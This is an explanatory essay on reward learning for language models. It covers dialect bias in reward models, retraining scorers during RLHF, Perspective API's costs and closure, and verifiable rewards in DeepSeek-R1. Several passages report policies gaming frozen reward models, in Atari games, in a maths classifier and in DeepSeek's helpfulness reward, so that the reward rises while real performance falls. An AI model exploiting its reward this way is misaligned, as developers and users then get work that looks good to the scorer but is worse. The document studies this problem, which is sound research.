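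For toxicity, Welbl and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also allows for how often raters use each label. It was 0.49 for the standard model's continuations. So people agreed about as well on which summary was better as on whether a text was toxic, at least when the researchers had trained them carefully. In the 2019 sentiment task, the labellers barely shared the researchers' idea of "positive and happy", and the reward model learned from the labellers. High agreement doesn't prove the standard is right, since labellers can share a bad habit, as they seem to have with copied summaries.

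Some disagreement reflects real differences between people. Piedras and colleagues object that toxicity datasets usually combine annotators' answers in a way that favours the majority, so a remark that only a minority finds threatening gets a low score. Reward models have the same problem, and training can make it worse. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer one style of reply and 20% prefer another. The Bradley-Terry scores then differ by log 4, or 1.39. If the two styles start out equally probable, the best policy at β = 1 uses the majority's style 80% of the time, matching the labellers' split. At β = 0.1 the odds are about a million to one, so the policy almost never uses the minority's style.

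### Are reward models biased against dialects too?

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of loss in 17 widely used reward models. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and used hand-written rules to translate the prompts and replies into African American English. All 17 models identified the preferred reply less often after translation. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one example, a user asks where to have a sick dog put down. The reward model scored a sympathetic reply that suggested seeing a vet higher than a refusal in mainstream English, but scored the refusal higher after translation.

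The reward models also scored the mainstream version of a reply 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations higher than the translated version. They did so even when the user wrote in African American English, though the gaps were somewhat smaller. A policy trained on these scores would learn to answer such users in mainstream English. Whether that is a failure depends on what the users want. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and others in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

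The translations are a weak point. Speakers of the dialect judged that the respelling rules kept the meaning well but rated the results only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may partly have penalised odd spelling. Mire and colleagues therefore also tested pairs that people had written, mostly tweets. The pattern did not hold on these pairs. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant preference. This test is also limited, because tweets are unlike the replies that reward models usually score and these had no prompts to go with them.

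*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) also found no uniform penalty. Reward models scored isolated words found only in African American English higher than words found only in standard English. In complete reasoning problems, some models penalised African American English on some tasks, and the size of the penalty varied by model and task.

Yang also found signs of a problem before any preference training. Using reasoning problems written in both dialects, she calculated how learning from each text would change the parameters of nine language models. The changes for two versions of the same problem were less alike than those for two unrelated texts in standard English. Both kinds of scorer usually start as pretrained language models, so either may begin with a poorer grasp of the dialect, regardless of who labels its data.

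The paired tweets that Xu and colleagues used make up most of the human-written pairs in the test by Mire and colleagues. On those tweets, detoxification consistently hurt GPT-2 more in African American English, whereas the reward models split almost evenly. The measures differ, since the first is the language model's perplexity after detoxification and the second is the reward model's score. Nobody in these studies trained a policy on a reward model and then measured how well it handled the dialect. Still, the bias of toxicity classifiers looks more consistent and has a known cause in the labels. The bias of reward models varies by model and task, so a developer who finds none in one model can't assume its replacement will be free of it.

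## What does retraining the reward during training add?

Retraining improves the scorer, whereas a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the text on which the scorer is reliable. To retrain the scorer, people label what the policy currently writes, and the developers train the scorer again with those labels included.

The earlier example with continuations A, B and C illustrates one cycle. The starting model writes C only 1% of the time, and the reward model gives C a 5 instead of the correct 0.

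1. The developers draw 1,000 pairs of continuations from the starting model and ask people which is better. Only about 20 pairs set C against A or B, so the reward model learns little about C and can easily get it wrong.
2. They train the policy against this reward model at β = 1, and C grows to about half of the output.
3. They draw 1,000 new pairs from the trained policy. About 500 now set C against A or B, and people choose C far less often than the reward model predicts.
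4. They retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together, which brings C's score down towards 0.
5. They train the policy again from the starting model. The best policy now writes A 47% of the time, B 53% and C less than 1%.

This finds errors efficiently because training makes overrated texts common. But the next policy may exploit a different error, and the correction depends on the quality of the labels. If the labellers like C, as Ziegler and colleagues' labellers liked copied sentences, retraining on new comparisons will keep its score high.

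### What happened in games when the labels stopped?

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, but halved the rate each time the number of training steps doubled. To test whether the later comparisons mattered, they also trained versions using only comparisons from the beginning of training.

These versions did poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the two sides repeated the same volley endlessly. This is probably because an untrained player loses almost every point, so its clips show very few won points. The researchers computed the labels from the game's real score, so a reward model can fail even with perfect labels if they all describe a beginner's play.

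Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested frozen reward models more severely. They first trained agents on nine games. They started each agent with demonstrations by an expert player, then collected up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest during training. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

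The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being trained, even though it had a finished reward model from its first step, which should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed, because it had found loopholes in the reward model. When comparisons kept arriving during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind, mostly when the labels were noisy.

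One agent had already reached a good result with the frozen reward models, so their loopholes must have been in states that agent hadn't visited or hadn't stayed in. If so, retraining corrects a reward model only in the states that one policy visits during training. A team that reuses the updated reward model to train a new policy can't count on the same protection.

Results from games may overstate the problem for language models. These agents had no KL penalty to keep them close to a starting policy, and they trained for up to 50 million steps, so they could move much further from the behaviour that people had labelled.

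### Does retraining help with language?

Ziegler and colleagues ran the same test on text. In their online version, labels kept arriving while the policy produced its 2 million training continuations. If N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, N the final total and f the fraction of training completed, the number of labels due by that point was

N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − f)²)

The researchers trained the reward model once before reinforcement learning began and then retrained it 19 times. Each time, they started from the original language model with a fresh last layer and trained for one pass on all the labels collected so far. Half of the later labels were due by 29% of the way through training and three quarters by the halfway point, and training paused if the labellers fell behind. In the offline version, all the labels came from the starting model's outputs.

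Labellers then compared the two policies:

| Task | Labels | Online preferred | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Retraining made no clear difference to style. It seems to have helped with summaries, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The figure for Reddit is 71% in the paper's introduction but 64% in its table. With online labels, the average ROUGE score was about 3 points higher on news but only 0.1 higher on Reddit, and according to a footnote, the news gap could be largely noise.

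Another row of the paper's results suggests how large that noise is. On Reddit, the online policy with 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against one with 30,000. More labels should not make a policy worse, so luck or the labellers' odd taste can apparently move a result by ten points. The advantage of online labels is probably real, since it is 14 or 15 points and appears on both summarisation tasks, but its size is uncertain. The same labellers favoured copied sentences, and the researchers noticed that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate, so the online policy may have won partly by copying more reliably.

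### Why would a simple goal need no retraining?

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed no fresh labels because they needed so few labels in total. Earlier research found that a language model can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of examples. The reward model starts as a language model, so it presumably already represents the difference between happy and unhappy text, and the comparisons only have to show which kind people want.

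The starting model's outputs also matter. GPT-2 can already write a cheerful sentence, so the first batch of comparisons contains good and bad examples of what the labellers are looking for. But only about one in five of the starting model's summaries was accurate. If accuracy is independent across samples, 41% of sets of four summaries contain no accurate one, and only 18% contain two or more. Labellers were therefore often choosing the least bad of four inaccurate summaries, and the reward model had few chances to learn what separates a good summary from a slightly better one.

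*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes this as a general problem. A reward model trained on a weak model's outputs is trained on mostly low-quality text, so its scores are less trustworthy for the higher-quality text that the policy learns to produce.

The policies' distance from the starting model probably matters too. The policies for the style tasks stayed within 6 to 10 nats of it, and Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that a frozen reward model could remain reliable over so short a distance. If distance does matter, the same sentiment task should start to need fresh labels under a weaker KL penalty, but the experiment doesn't test that.

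### Why did developers move to batches?

Online collection gave the best summaries, but Ziegler and colleagues decided against using it again. Labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning all had to run together, and a bug in any of them stopped the whole system. Faults were also hard to trace because the team could not change one part while keeping the others fixed. They often debugged an online run by temporarily switching to offline training.

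Label quality was the worst problem. A labelling company normally checks its labellers over time and discards the work of careless ones. In an online run, by the time the company had identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's answers, and the policy might have been trained on the resulting rewards. The company also mixed in test questions with known answers, prepared from the starting model's outputs. As the policy changed, the real questions stopped resembling the test questions, so an inattentive labeller could in principle have learned to spot the tests. The researchers blame the online setting for their not noticing that labellers were rewarding copying.

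They expected online collection to be essential, so they gathered the offline labels with the same rushed procedure. This makes the comparison between the two versions fairer, since both had labels of similar quality, but nobody tested offline collection at its best, with slow and careful checking.

As a compromise, they proposed collecting a batch of comparisons, training the reward model, freezing it while the policy trains, and then collecting a new batch from the new policy. This gives the company time to check each batch and lets the developers repair one stage without disturbing the others. They cite a 2016 dialogue study in which batched and online training performed about equally well in simulation.

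Stiennon and colleagues adopted this plan the following year. Their labellers compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the human-written references and several other systems, and the team retrained on everything collected so far. Labellers agreed with researchers much more often than in 2019, but the team had also begun training its labellers closely, so the improvement can't be credited to batching alone. The team kept changing its procedures as labels accumulated, so the project doesn't isolate the effect of each new batch.

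Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used much the same procedure as Stiennon and colleagues, but called it "iterated online RLHF" because the labels come from recent policies. Stiennon and colleagues call theirs "offline" because labels don't arrive during a training run. In each round, Anthropic trained a new policy instead of continuing with the old one. It also gave crowdworkers several versions of the assistant at once, from different rounds and stages of training, which made the text they compared more varied.

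Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the new rounds, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained another pair of policies on datasets of equal size, and included comparisons of recent policies' outputs in only one of the datasets. Crowdworkers again preferred the policy trained with those comparisons. This is better evidence that fresh labels help than the 2019 summaries provide.

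Meta followed a similar weekly schedule for Llama 2, its 2023 model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Meta began with 1.5 million existing comparisons and kept them in the data mixture throughout. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) attributes significant gains in both Claude and Llama 2 to repeated rounds, but notes that outsiders can't fully check this because the companies did not release all their data and training details.

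### Do the gains shrink with each round?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this in a four-round simulation. A 7-billion-parameter reward model acted as the labeller and supplied the gold reward. In each round it compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on these comparisons. They then trained a 410-million-parameter policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty, which made over-optimisation more likely. They repeated almost every version eight times.

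Each round of retraining brought the learned reward closer to the gold reward and raised the gold reward that the policy reached, but most methods improved little after the third round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances, though every method still over-optimised slightly.

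Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, this method had four times as many comparisons as the first-round reward model, and more data helps by itself. Another version trained each reward model only on the latest round's comparisons. It also did much better, even though it had no more data than in the first round, so its improvement must have come from which model's text the labeller compared rather than from the number of labels.

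Where the policy started each round also mattered. Returning to the original model, as Anthropic had done, was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the previous policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, partly because its outputs had become too uniform for further training to explore alternatives. Its average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and the model that policy had started from gave steady improvement, but did not rescue the runs that had gone badly wrong. Improving the reward model therefore may not fix a policy that has already learned to exploit a bad one.

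Wolf and colleagues also explain why repeated retraining isn't guaranteed to converge. They use the idea of a stable model, which comes from research on predictions that change what they predict. Here, a reward model is stable if developers can train a policy against it, retrain the reward model on that policy's outputs and get the same reward model back. By a 2020 theorem, repeated retraining approaches a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, particularly when β is as low as the 0.0001 used in these experiments, because tiny differences in reward then become huge differences in probability. A stronger KL penalty would make the policy less sensitive to such differences and convergence more likely, but each round would bring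 less improvement.

All these labels came from a single, perfectly consistent model. With people, later rounds might also bring more disagreement between labellers, as Stiennon and colleagues observed once the summaries had improved. The gains from fresh comparisons could then level off sooner.

### Can policy and reward train together?

Ziegler and colleagues tried to train the policy and the reward model as one network with two outputs, hoping that the reward model would improve along with the policy and stay hard to exploit. This didn't work because they had at most 60,000 labels but 2 million policy continuations, and to keep the reward output accurate they had to repeat the labels so often that it memorised them. Ibarz and colleagues also tried sharing parameters and found no significant improvement.

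In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) kept the policy and the reward model separate but updated both at every training step. They didn't need human labels because the task was mathematics. Their reward model is a text classifier that takes a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and estimates the probability that the response is correct. They trained it on 58,700 responses to which a rule-based checker and a language model had given the same label.

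In each step, the policy writes 16 responses to a question, the classifier scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. The program then picks a response that the rule-based checker marks as correct and has a language model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model learns to score the original above the rewritten version, using the Bradley-Terry loss. This design can tolerate a checker that rejects many correct responses, as long as those it accepts are nearly always correct. In a test on 1,098 responses, 96% of those the checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones, often because it failed to recognise an answer in an unusual format.

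The table gives the average accuracy on five sets of maths problems:

| Reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Classifier, frozen | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Classifier, updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints 38.91% for Qwen with the frozen classifier, but its five scores average 29.2%.)

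With the frozen classifier, both policies ended up much worse at maths than before training. Qwen's accuracy on one test set fell sharply around step 120, just as the classifier's average reward jumped to nearly 1. When the classifier was updated during training, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The updated classifier's advantage over the rule-based checker is only half a percentage point, small enough to be chance, so the experiment is much better evidence that a frozen classifier fails than that an updated one beats simple rules.

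The classifier's accuracy on a standard test stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout the updates, compared with 89.4% for the frozen version. The two were about equally accurate, yet only one led to collapse. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses is evidently a poor predictor of whether a policy will learn to exploit a scorer's weaknesses.

It is less clear how the updates prevented the collapse. In the simple account of retraining, people label the responses that exploit the reward. Here the wrong answers used for training were made by rewriting correct ones, so the classifier may never have trained on the responses that had fooled the frozen version. Hong and colleagues attribute the result to the classifier adapting as the policy changes. A reward that keeps changing may also be harder to exploit, regardless of what the classifier learns.

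### Could a toxicity classifier be retrained in the same way?

The method doesn't require comparisons. A team could sample the policy's outputs, have people mark each one toxic or harmless, add these labels to the forum comments and retrain the classifier. This should remove false alarms like those Welbl and colleagues found on text about Belgian-style beer and bassoon lessons. But the classifier would no longer be off the shelf. The team would need labellers and instructions, and would have to decide for itself what counts as toxic.

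Whether a team updates the scorer is therefore a separate choice from what it asks people:

| | Scorer stays frozen | Scorer learns from the current policy's text |
|---|---|---|
| Each text gets a category | Faal and colleagues' toxicity classifier | Hong and colleagues' maths classifier |
| People or a simulated labeller compare texts | Ziegler and colleagues' offline runs | Stiennon and colleagues; Bai and colleagues; Wolf and colleagues |

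Several results are easier to interpret when retraining the reward is considered separately from learning it from human comparisons. The policy that beat the sentiment classifier on 77% of passages used a reward model that was never retrained, so retraining does not explain its win. Updating the maths classifier prevented the collapse that occurred when it was frozen, even without human preferences, so a lack of comparisons did not cause that collapse.

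In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues still updated the reward model during training and changed only the labels, from comparisons of clips to each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better for simulated robots, where rewards varied widely in size and were therefore hard to predict. In Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better. The result is only a rough guide to a toxicity classifier, because the true rewards were numerical scores rather than categories and the tasks didn't involve language.

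Retraining can improve how accurately a scorer measures its criterion, but it can't broaden that criterion. No matter how many times a toxicity classifier is retrained, it would still give the highest score to a reply that praises bread without telling a baker why their loaves won't rise.

Category labels also become less informative as the policy improves. In the earlier example of a detoxified model, the classifier flags only 14 texts in 1,000, so people can quickly check those for false alarms. The toxic texts it missed are hard to find among the other 986, and they are the errors that matter for exploitation because they earned a high reward. Comparisons stay informative because one of two harmless replies can still be more useful than the other.

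## What does each cost, and who controls it?

Retraining a scorer on the policy's own text requires paying people to label that text. A team that uses an existing classifier as its reward avoids this cost because someone else has already paid for the classifier's labels. Jigsaw did so for Perspective, collecting millions of comments from publishers and asking panels of ten people to rate them, according to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017).

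If ten people each spent ten seconds rating every one of the 1.8 million comments in Jigsaw's public dataset, the work would take about 50,000 hours. At one minute each, the 60,000 comparisons that Ziegler and colleagues bought for each summarisation task would take 1,000 hours, and the 5,000 for sentiment would take 83. Labelling data for a toxicity classifier can therefore take a lot of work, but other researchers can reuse the labels. Faal and colleagues trained their classifier on Jigsaw's labels without hiring any labellers.

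Comparisons usually serve only the task they were made for, though some carry over to other tasks. Stiennon and colleagues collected theirs on Reddit posts, and without further labels the resulting policy also wrote news summaries nearly as good as the references, though those references set a low standard.

### What do comparisons cost besides the labeller's minute?

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers for the best of four texts instead of the better of two partly to save money, since a labeller who has read the prompt once can judge more text. For 5% of the questions, they also collected answers from five different labellers to measure agreement as a form of quality control. This alone increased the number of labels by 20%.

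Testing the policies took more judgements than training them. For sentiment, the paper reports four comparisons between policies, each with three votes on 1,024 passages, for a total of 12,288 judgements. The winning policy was trained with 5,000. A team with a classifier reward needs the same tests to learn what readers think. Faal and colleagues used Perspective to grade the text instead of collecting human judgements.

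Stiennon and colleagues recruited labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. A count of comparisons leaves out the hours they spent training and checking them. It also leaves out the engineering work, which was heaviest when labelling had to run alongside model training.

Labelling toxic text can also harm the people who do it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) cite earlier research to warn that reading highly toxic content puts evaluators at risk of lasting psychological harm. Reusing a classifier requires no new labelling, although Jigsaw's raters have already faced this risk. The risk added by a learned reward depends on the task. People who compare summaries of news articles seldom have to read abuse, whereas Anthropic's workers on the harmlessness task had to prompt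 a model to produce it.

### What changes when a model makes the comparisons?

In 2022, developers began to replace some labellers with language models. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) describes Anthropic's 2022 method, Constitutional AI. The model first criticises and revises its own replies according to a written list of principles, and learns from the revisions. Reinforcement learning then uses a model's feedback on replies instead of people's. People still write the principles, but they have far fewer replies to judge.

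If a model took one second per comparison (an invented figure), one copy could make 60,000 comparisons in about 17 hours, and several copies could share the work. Developers then pay for computing instead of labour, and fewer people have to read the worst text. But the comparisons repeat the judging model's mistakes, and whoever chooses that model and writes its principles now controls the criterion. If the judging model is hosted, the developers also depend on the company that runs it.

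### Who can score 2 million texts?

PPO needs a score for every text that the policy writes, and Ziegler and colleagues' policies each wrote 2 million during training. The time this takes depends on the scorer. Surana and colleagues give the limit on free use of Perspective as one query a second, but limits varied, and Jigsaw allowed ten a second for the experiments in *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025). The human rate in the table is an assumption.

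| Work | Rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| People make 5,000 comparisons | One a minute | 83 hours |
| People make 60,000 comparisons | One a minute | 1,000 hours |
| People score 2 million outputs | One a minute | 33,333 hours |
| Hosted service scores 2 million outputs | One a second | 23 days |
| Hosted service scores 2 million outputs | Ten a second | 2.3 days |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 33,333 hours is nearly 17 years of work for one person. In RLHF, people therefore judge a small sample, and a model trained on their judgments scores the rest.

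A hosted classifier was slow at the basic rate but still usable. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used the Perspective API's score as the reward with 85,000 training prompts, and scoring one continuation of each would take about a day at one query a second. Users could ask for a higher quota, according to Jigsaw's *A Guide to Help You Get Started with Perspective API*, and several teams trained against the live service. They included Lu and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues, who rewarded each sentence separately, which multiplied the number of calls.

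A classifier on the team's own machines removes the wait. Faal and colleagues trained on 150,000 or 200,000 texts (the paper gives both figures). Their version of PPO also needed a score for the continuation made of the most probable tokens, which doubled the number of calls. Scoring all of these through a service limited to one query a second would have taken between three and a half and five days. They used Perspective only after training, to grade 80,000 continuations per model, which would take about 22 hours per model at that rate.

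Researchers can now copy ready-made examples. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) largely follows an official example from TRL, a software library for this kind of training. Its reward comes from a downloadable toxicity detector, and a second detector grades the results on 500 prompts at every training step. At one query a second, this grading would have taken more than eight minutes per step. The second detector's name, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, suggests that it was built for Danish. The prompts are in English, so the grades may not mean much.

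### Does a classifier save computing?

Using a small classifier as the reward model saves fewer parameters than its size suggests, because training also requires other large networks. Stiennon and colleagues gave the policy, the reward model and the network that predicts the expected reward the same number of parameters, and the KL penalty requires a copy of the starting model as well. At 6.7 billion parameters each, the four networks total 26.8 billion. Replacing the reward model with a 110-million-parameter classifier like Faal and colleagues' would leave 20.2 billion, about a quarter less. The saving in labels is much larger.

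With either reward, developers train the model once, while methods that steer a model as it writes need extra computation for every text. Surana and colleagues measured one of these methods, DExperts. At each token, it combines the predictions of GPT-2 with those of two more copies, one trained on toxic comments and one on harmless ones. This raised the time per text from 0.2 to 2 seconds, which adds 1,000 hours over 2 million texts.

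### What happened when Jigsaw changed Perspective?

Jigsaw said that it couldn't announce every update to Perspective. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* and found that about 10,000 labels had changed. The number of toxic prompts fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. (The figure in the paper's text is 49%.) The dataset originally had 25,000 sentences in the most toxic quarter of Perspective's scale, and after rescoring it had only 5,228.

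Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the toxicity results in HELM, a public benchmark of language models that was then about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of the 37 models, which led to 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd when its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

Comparisons between old and new methods are affected most. UDDIA, a detoxification method, had an average worst-case toxicity score of 0.332 when it was published. A few months later, the same text scored 0.236. A rival method tested at the later date and compared with the published figure could have looked about 0.1 better without being any less toxic.

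An update can also change the result of a training run. Suppose it cut every toxicity score by a third, roughly the drop in the average for these prompts. The gaps between scores would also shrink by a third, so a gap of 0.3 would become 0.2. According to the formula for the best policy, at β = 0.1 the larger gap multiplies the odds in favour of the milder text by 20 and the smaller one by only 7.4. A team that reran its old code with the same settings would get a more toxic policy and might not know why.

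Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. Teams training against a hosted classifier could do the same before each run to detect changes to the classifier, though they couldn't undo them.

Users also had little control over details that Jigsaw did not document. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. This limit hardly affects experiments with continuations of 20 tokens, but a policy that wrote long replies would have lost no reward for anything after that point.

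Perspective may have been no worse than its competitors in any of this. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that its faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published training data, model descriptions and its own tests for bias. Outsiders have no comparable evidence about closed services.

### What will people lose when Perspective closes?

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped considering requests for higher quotas in February and isn't offering direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as a detector, 50 used it to measure online discussion, and others used it to filter training data or evaluate language models.

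How much of an experiment people can still repeat depends on which steps used Perspective. Nobody will be able to rerun *Quark*'s toxicity training as published, because each run produces new text that needs Perspective scores. Faal and colleagues' training is repeatable in principle, since anyone can download BERT, GPT-2 and Jigsaw's comments, but their evaluation isn't, because it relied on Perspective. The versions of Perspective used in the older papers were gone long before the closure, because Jigsaw had replaced them.

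To preserve what scores they could, Hartmann and colleagues sent Perspective 6.2 million texts from 77 public datasets between May and August 2026 and obtained scores for 5.9 million. For each text they released an identifier, six scores and the query time, but not the text itself. Anyone who wants the text has to get it from the original dataset, and some posts from social platforms may no longer be available.

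These scores show how the last version of Perspective rated existing texts. Developers can use them to check how closely a new classifier matches Perspective, and could probably train one to imitate it. They can't use the archive directly as a reward because it has no scores for the new text a policy writes. An imitation could score that text, but it would make its own errors, which the policy could exploit.

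### Do downloadable classifiers avoid the problem?

A user who keeps the model file and the software to run it can score the same text years later and get the same number, even if a hosted service has changed or closed.

Open classifiers may still reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as the most used open alternative, learned from data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), the classifier ToxicBert made the same decision as Perspective on 96.1% of texts. This agreement means less if most of the texts were harmless, and both classifiers can be wrong when they agree. Perspective's F1 score was only 0.58 when measured against a majority vote of three of the researchers.

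Some newer tools again make users depend on the provider. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has thirteen fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind the "latest" label through which users reach it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are downloadable, and the user supplies a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. The user therefore controls the criterion, but anyone repeating the result needs the policy's exact wording as well as the model.

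### Can outsiders reproduce a learned reward?

Outsiders can reproduce a reward model learned from human comparisons only if its developers publish enough, and some have. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, their human evaluation data and code for running their 1.3-billion-parameter models. Another team can train its own reward model on those comparisons, at any size and with any loss function. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are also available. Sun and colleagues used them in experiments, as did Wang and colleagues.

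Ziegler and colleagues released less. Their code covers only the offline version and works only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They published only some of the labels they collected, and those came from runs with the larger model. Anyone repeating their online summarisation runs would have to hire labellers again.

Commercial assistants such as Claude, whose developers kept some of their data private, are even harder to check. An outsider can talk to such an assistant but can't inspect the reward that shaped it, or tell which of its behaviours came from the labellers and which from the developers' instructions. With Perspective, outsiders could at least submit a sentence and see its score.

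Even a complete set of comparisons covers only the outputs that people saw. A team continuing the work with a new policy needs fresh judgements, and the original labellers have probably moved on. The companies that supply labellers can also change their staff between batches, which may shift the standard without anyone deciding to change it. The team can check how closely new labellers' judgements match the old ones by having them redo a sample of the published comparisons.

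## When is a fixed reward the better choice?

Anyone with an answer key and a program that checks answers against it can recompute a reward exactly, without hiring labellers. Developers kept using this kind of fixed reward after learned rewards were introduced. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used rules to score maths and programming problems, because a policy has trouble manipulating rules, and a reward model to score tasks such as creative writing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now depend on programmed checks.

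In principle, a fixed reward should work well if success can be checked, the scorer's errors are rare and hard for the policy to reach, and the goal stays the same as the policy improves. Maths problems with short numerical answers come closest to meeting all three conditions.

### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. For maths problems, the policy must put its final answer in a marked place, and the program gives a reward of 1 if that answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For programming problems, the program runs the policy's code on test cases. Like ROUGE, such a check is a formula, but it tests whether an answer is right.

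DeepSeek trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that doesn't need a second network to predict the expected reward. The policy writes a group of responses to each question, and GRPO calculates how strongly to raise or lower the probability of each one:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

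DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how far a policy can improve with this kind of reward. The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without demonstrations of reasoning. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million responses. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. Accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

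Almost nothing kept this policy close to its starting point. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek reset it to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original model. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that a frozen reward model would eventually fail with so little constraint. DeepSeek says it avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing and complicates the process.

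R1-Zero had weaknesses that its reward didn't measure. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was poor at writing and at general questions. For R1, the main model, DeepSeek started with some demonstrations and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered performance on programming problems.

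A final stage of 1,700 steps combined the programmed checks with two reward models. One scored helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 pairs of replies that DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, had compared. The other was a safety classifier trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps because it found that the policy could learn to exploit them if they were used for longer. In its example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming. This is only indirect support for avoiding reward models in maths, since the helpfulness model was not trained to judge reasoning.

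### What if the checker rejects a correct answer?

A checker may reject a correct answer because it is written in a different form from the reference answer, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on responses to problems from four maths datasets. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, after finding that these closely matched two people's judgements on 1,000 examples. About 99% or more of the answers each checker accepted were correct. But the simplest checker accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and the other two accepted 92% and 93%. On general science questions, the three accepted between 35% and 58% of correct answers.

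The checkers also missed more correct answers when stronger models wrote them. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models can solve some of the problems whose answers are hard to compare. The checker therefore measures the same goal less accurately as the policy improves.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models re-examine about 226,000 responses that another checker had marked wrong. The two models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. (The abstract gives this figure as a share of all responses, which must be a slip.) During training, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of responses. Early on, it rejected every response to half of the problems, although only 35% really had no correct response. GRPO learned nothing from the remaining 15% of problems, which would have been among the most useful because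 the policy could only just solve them.

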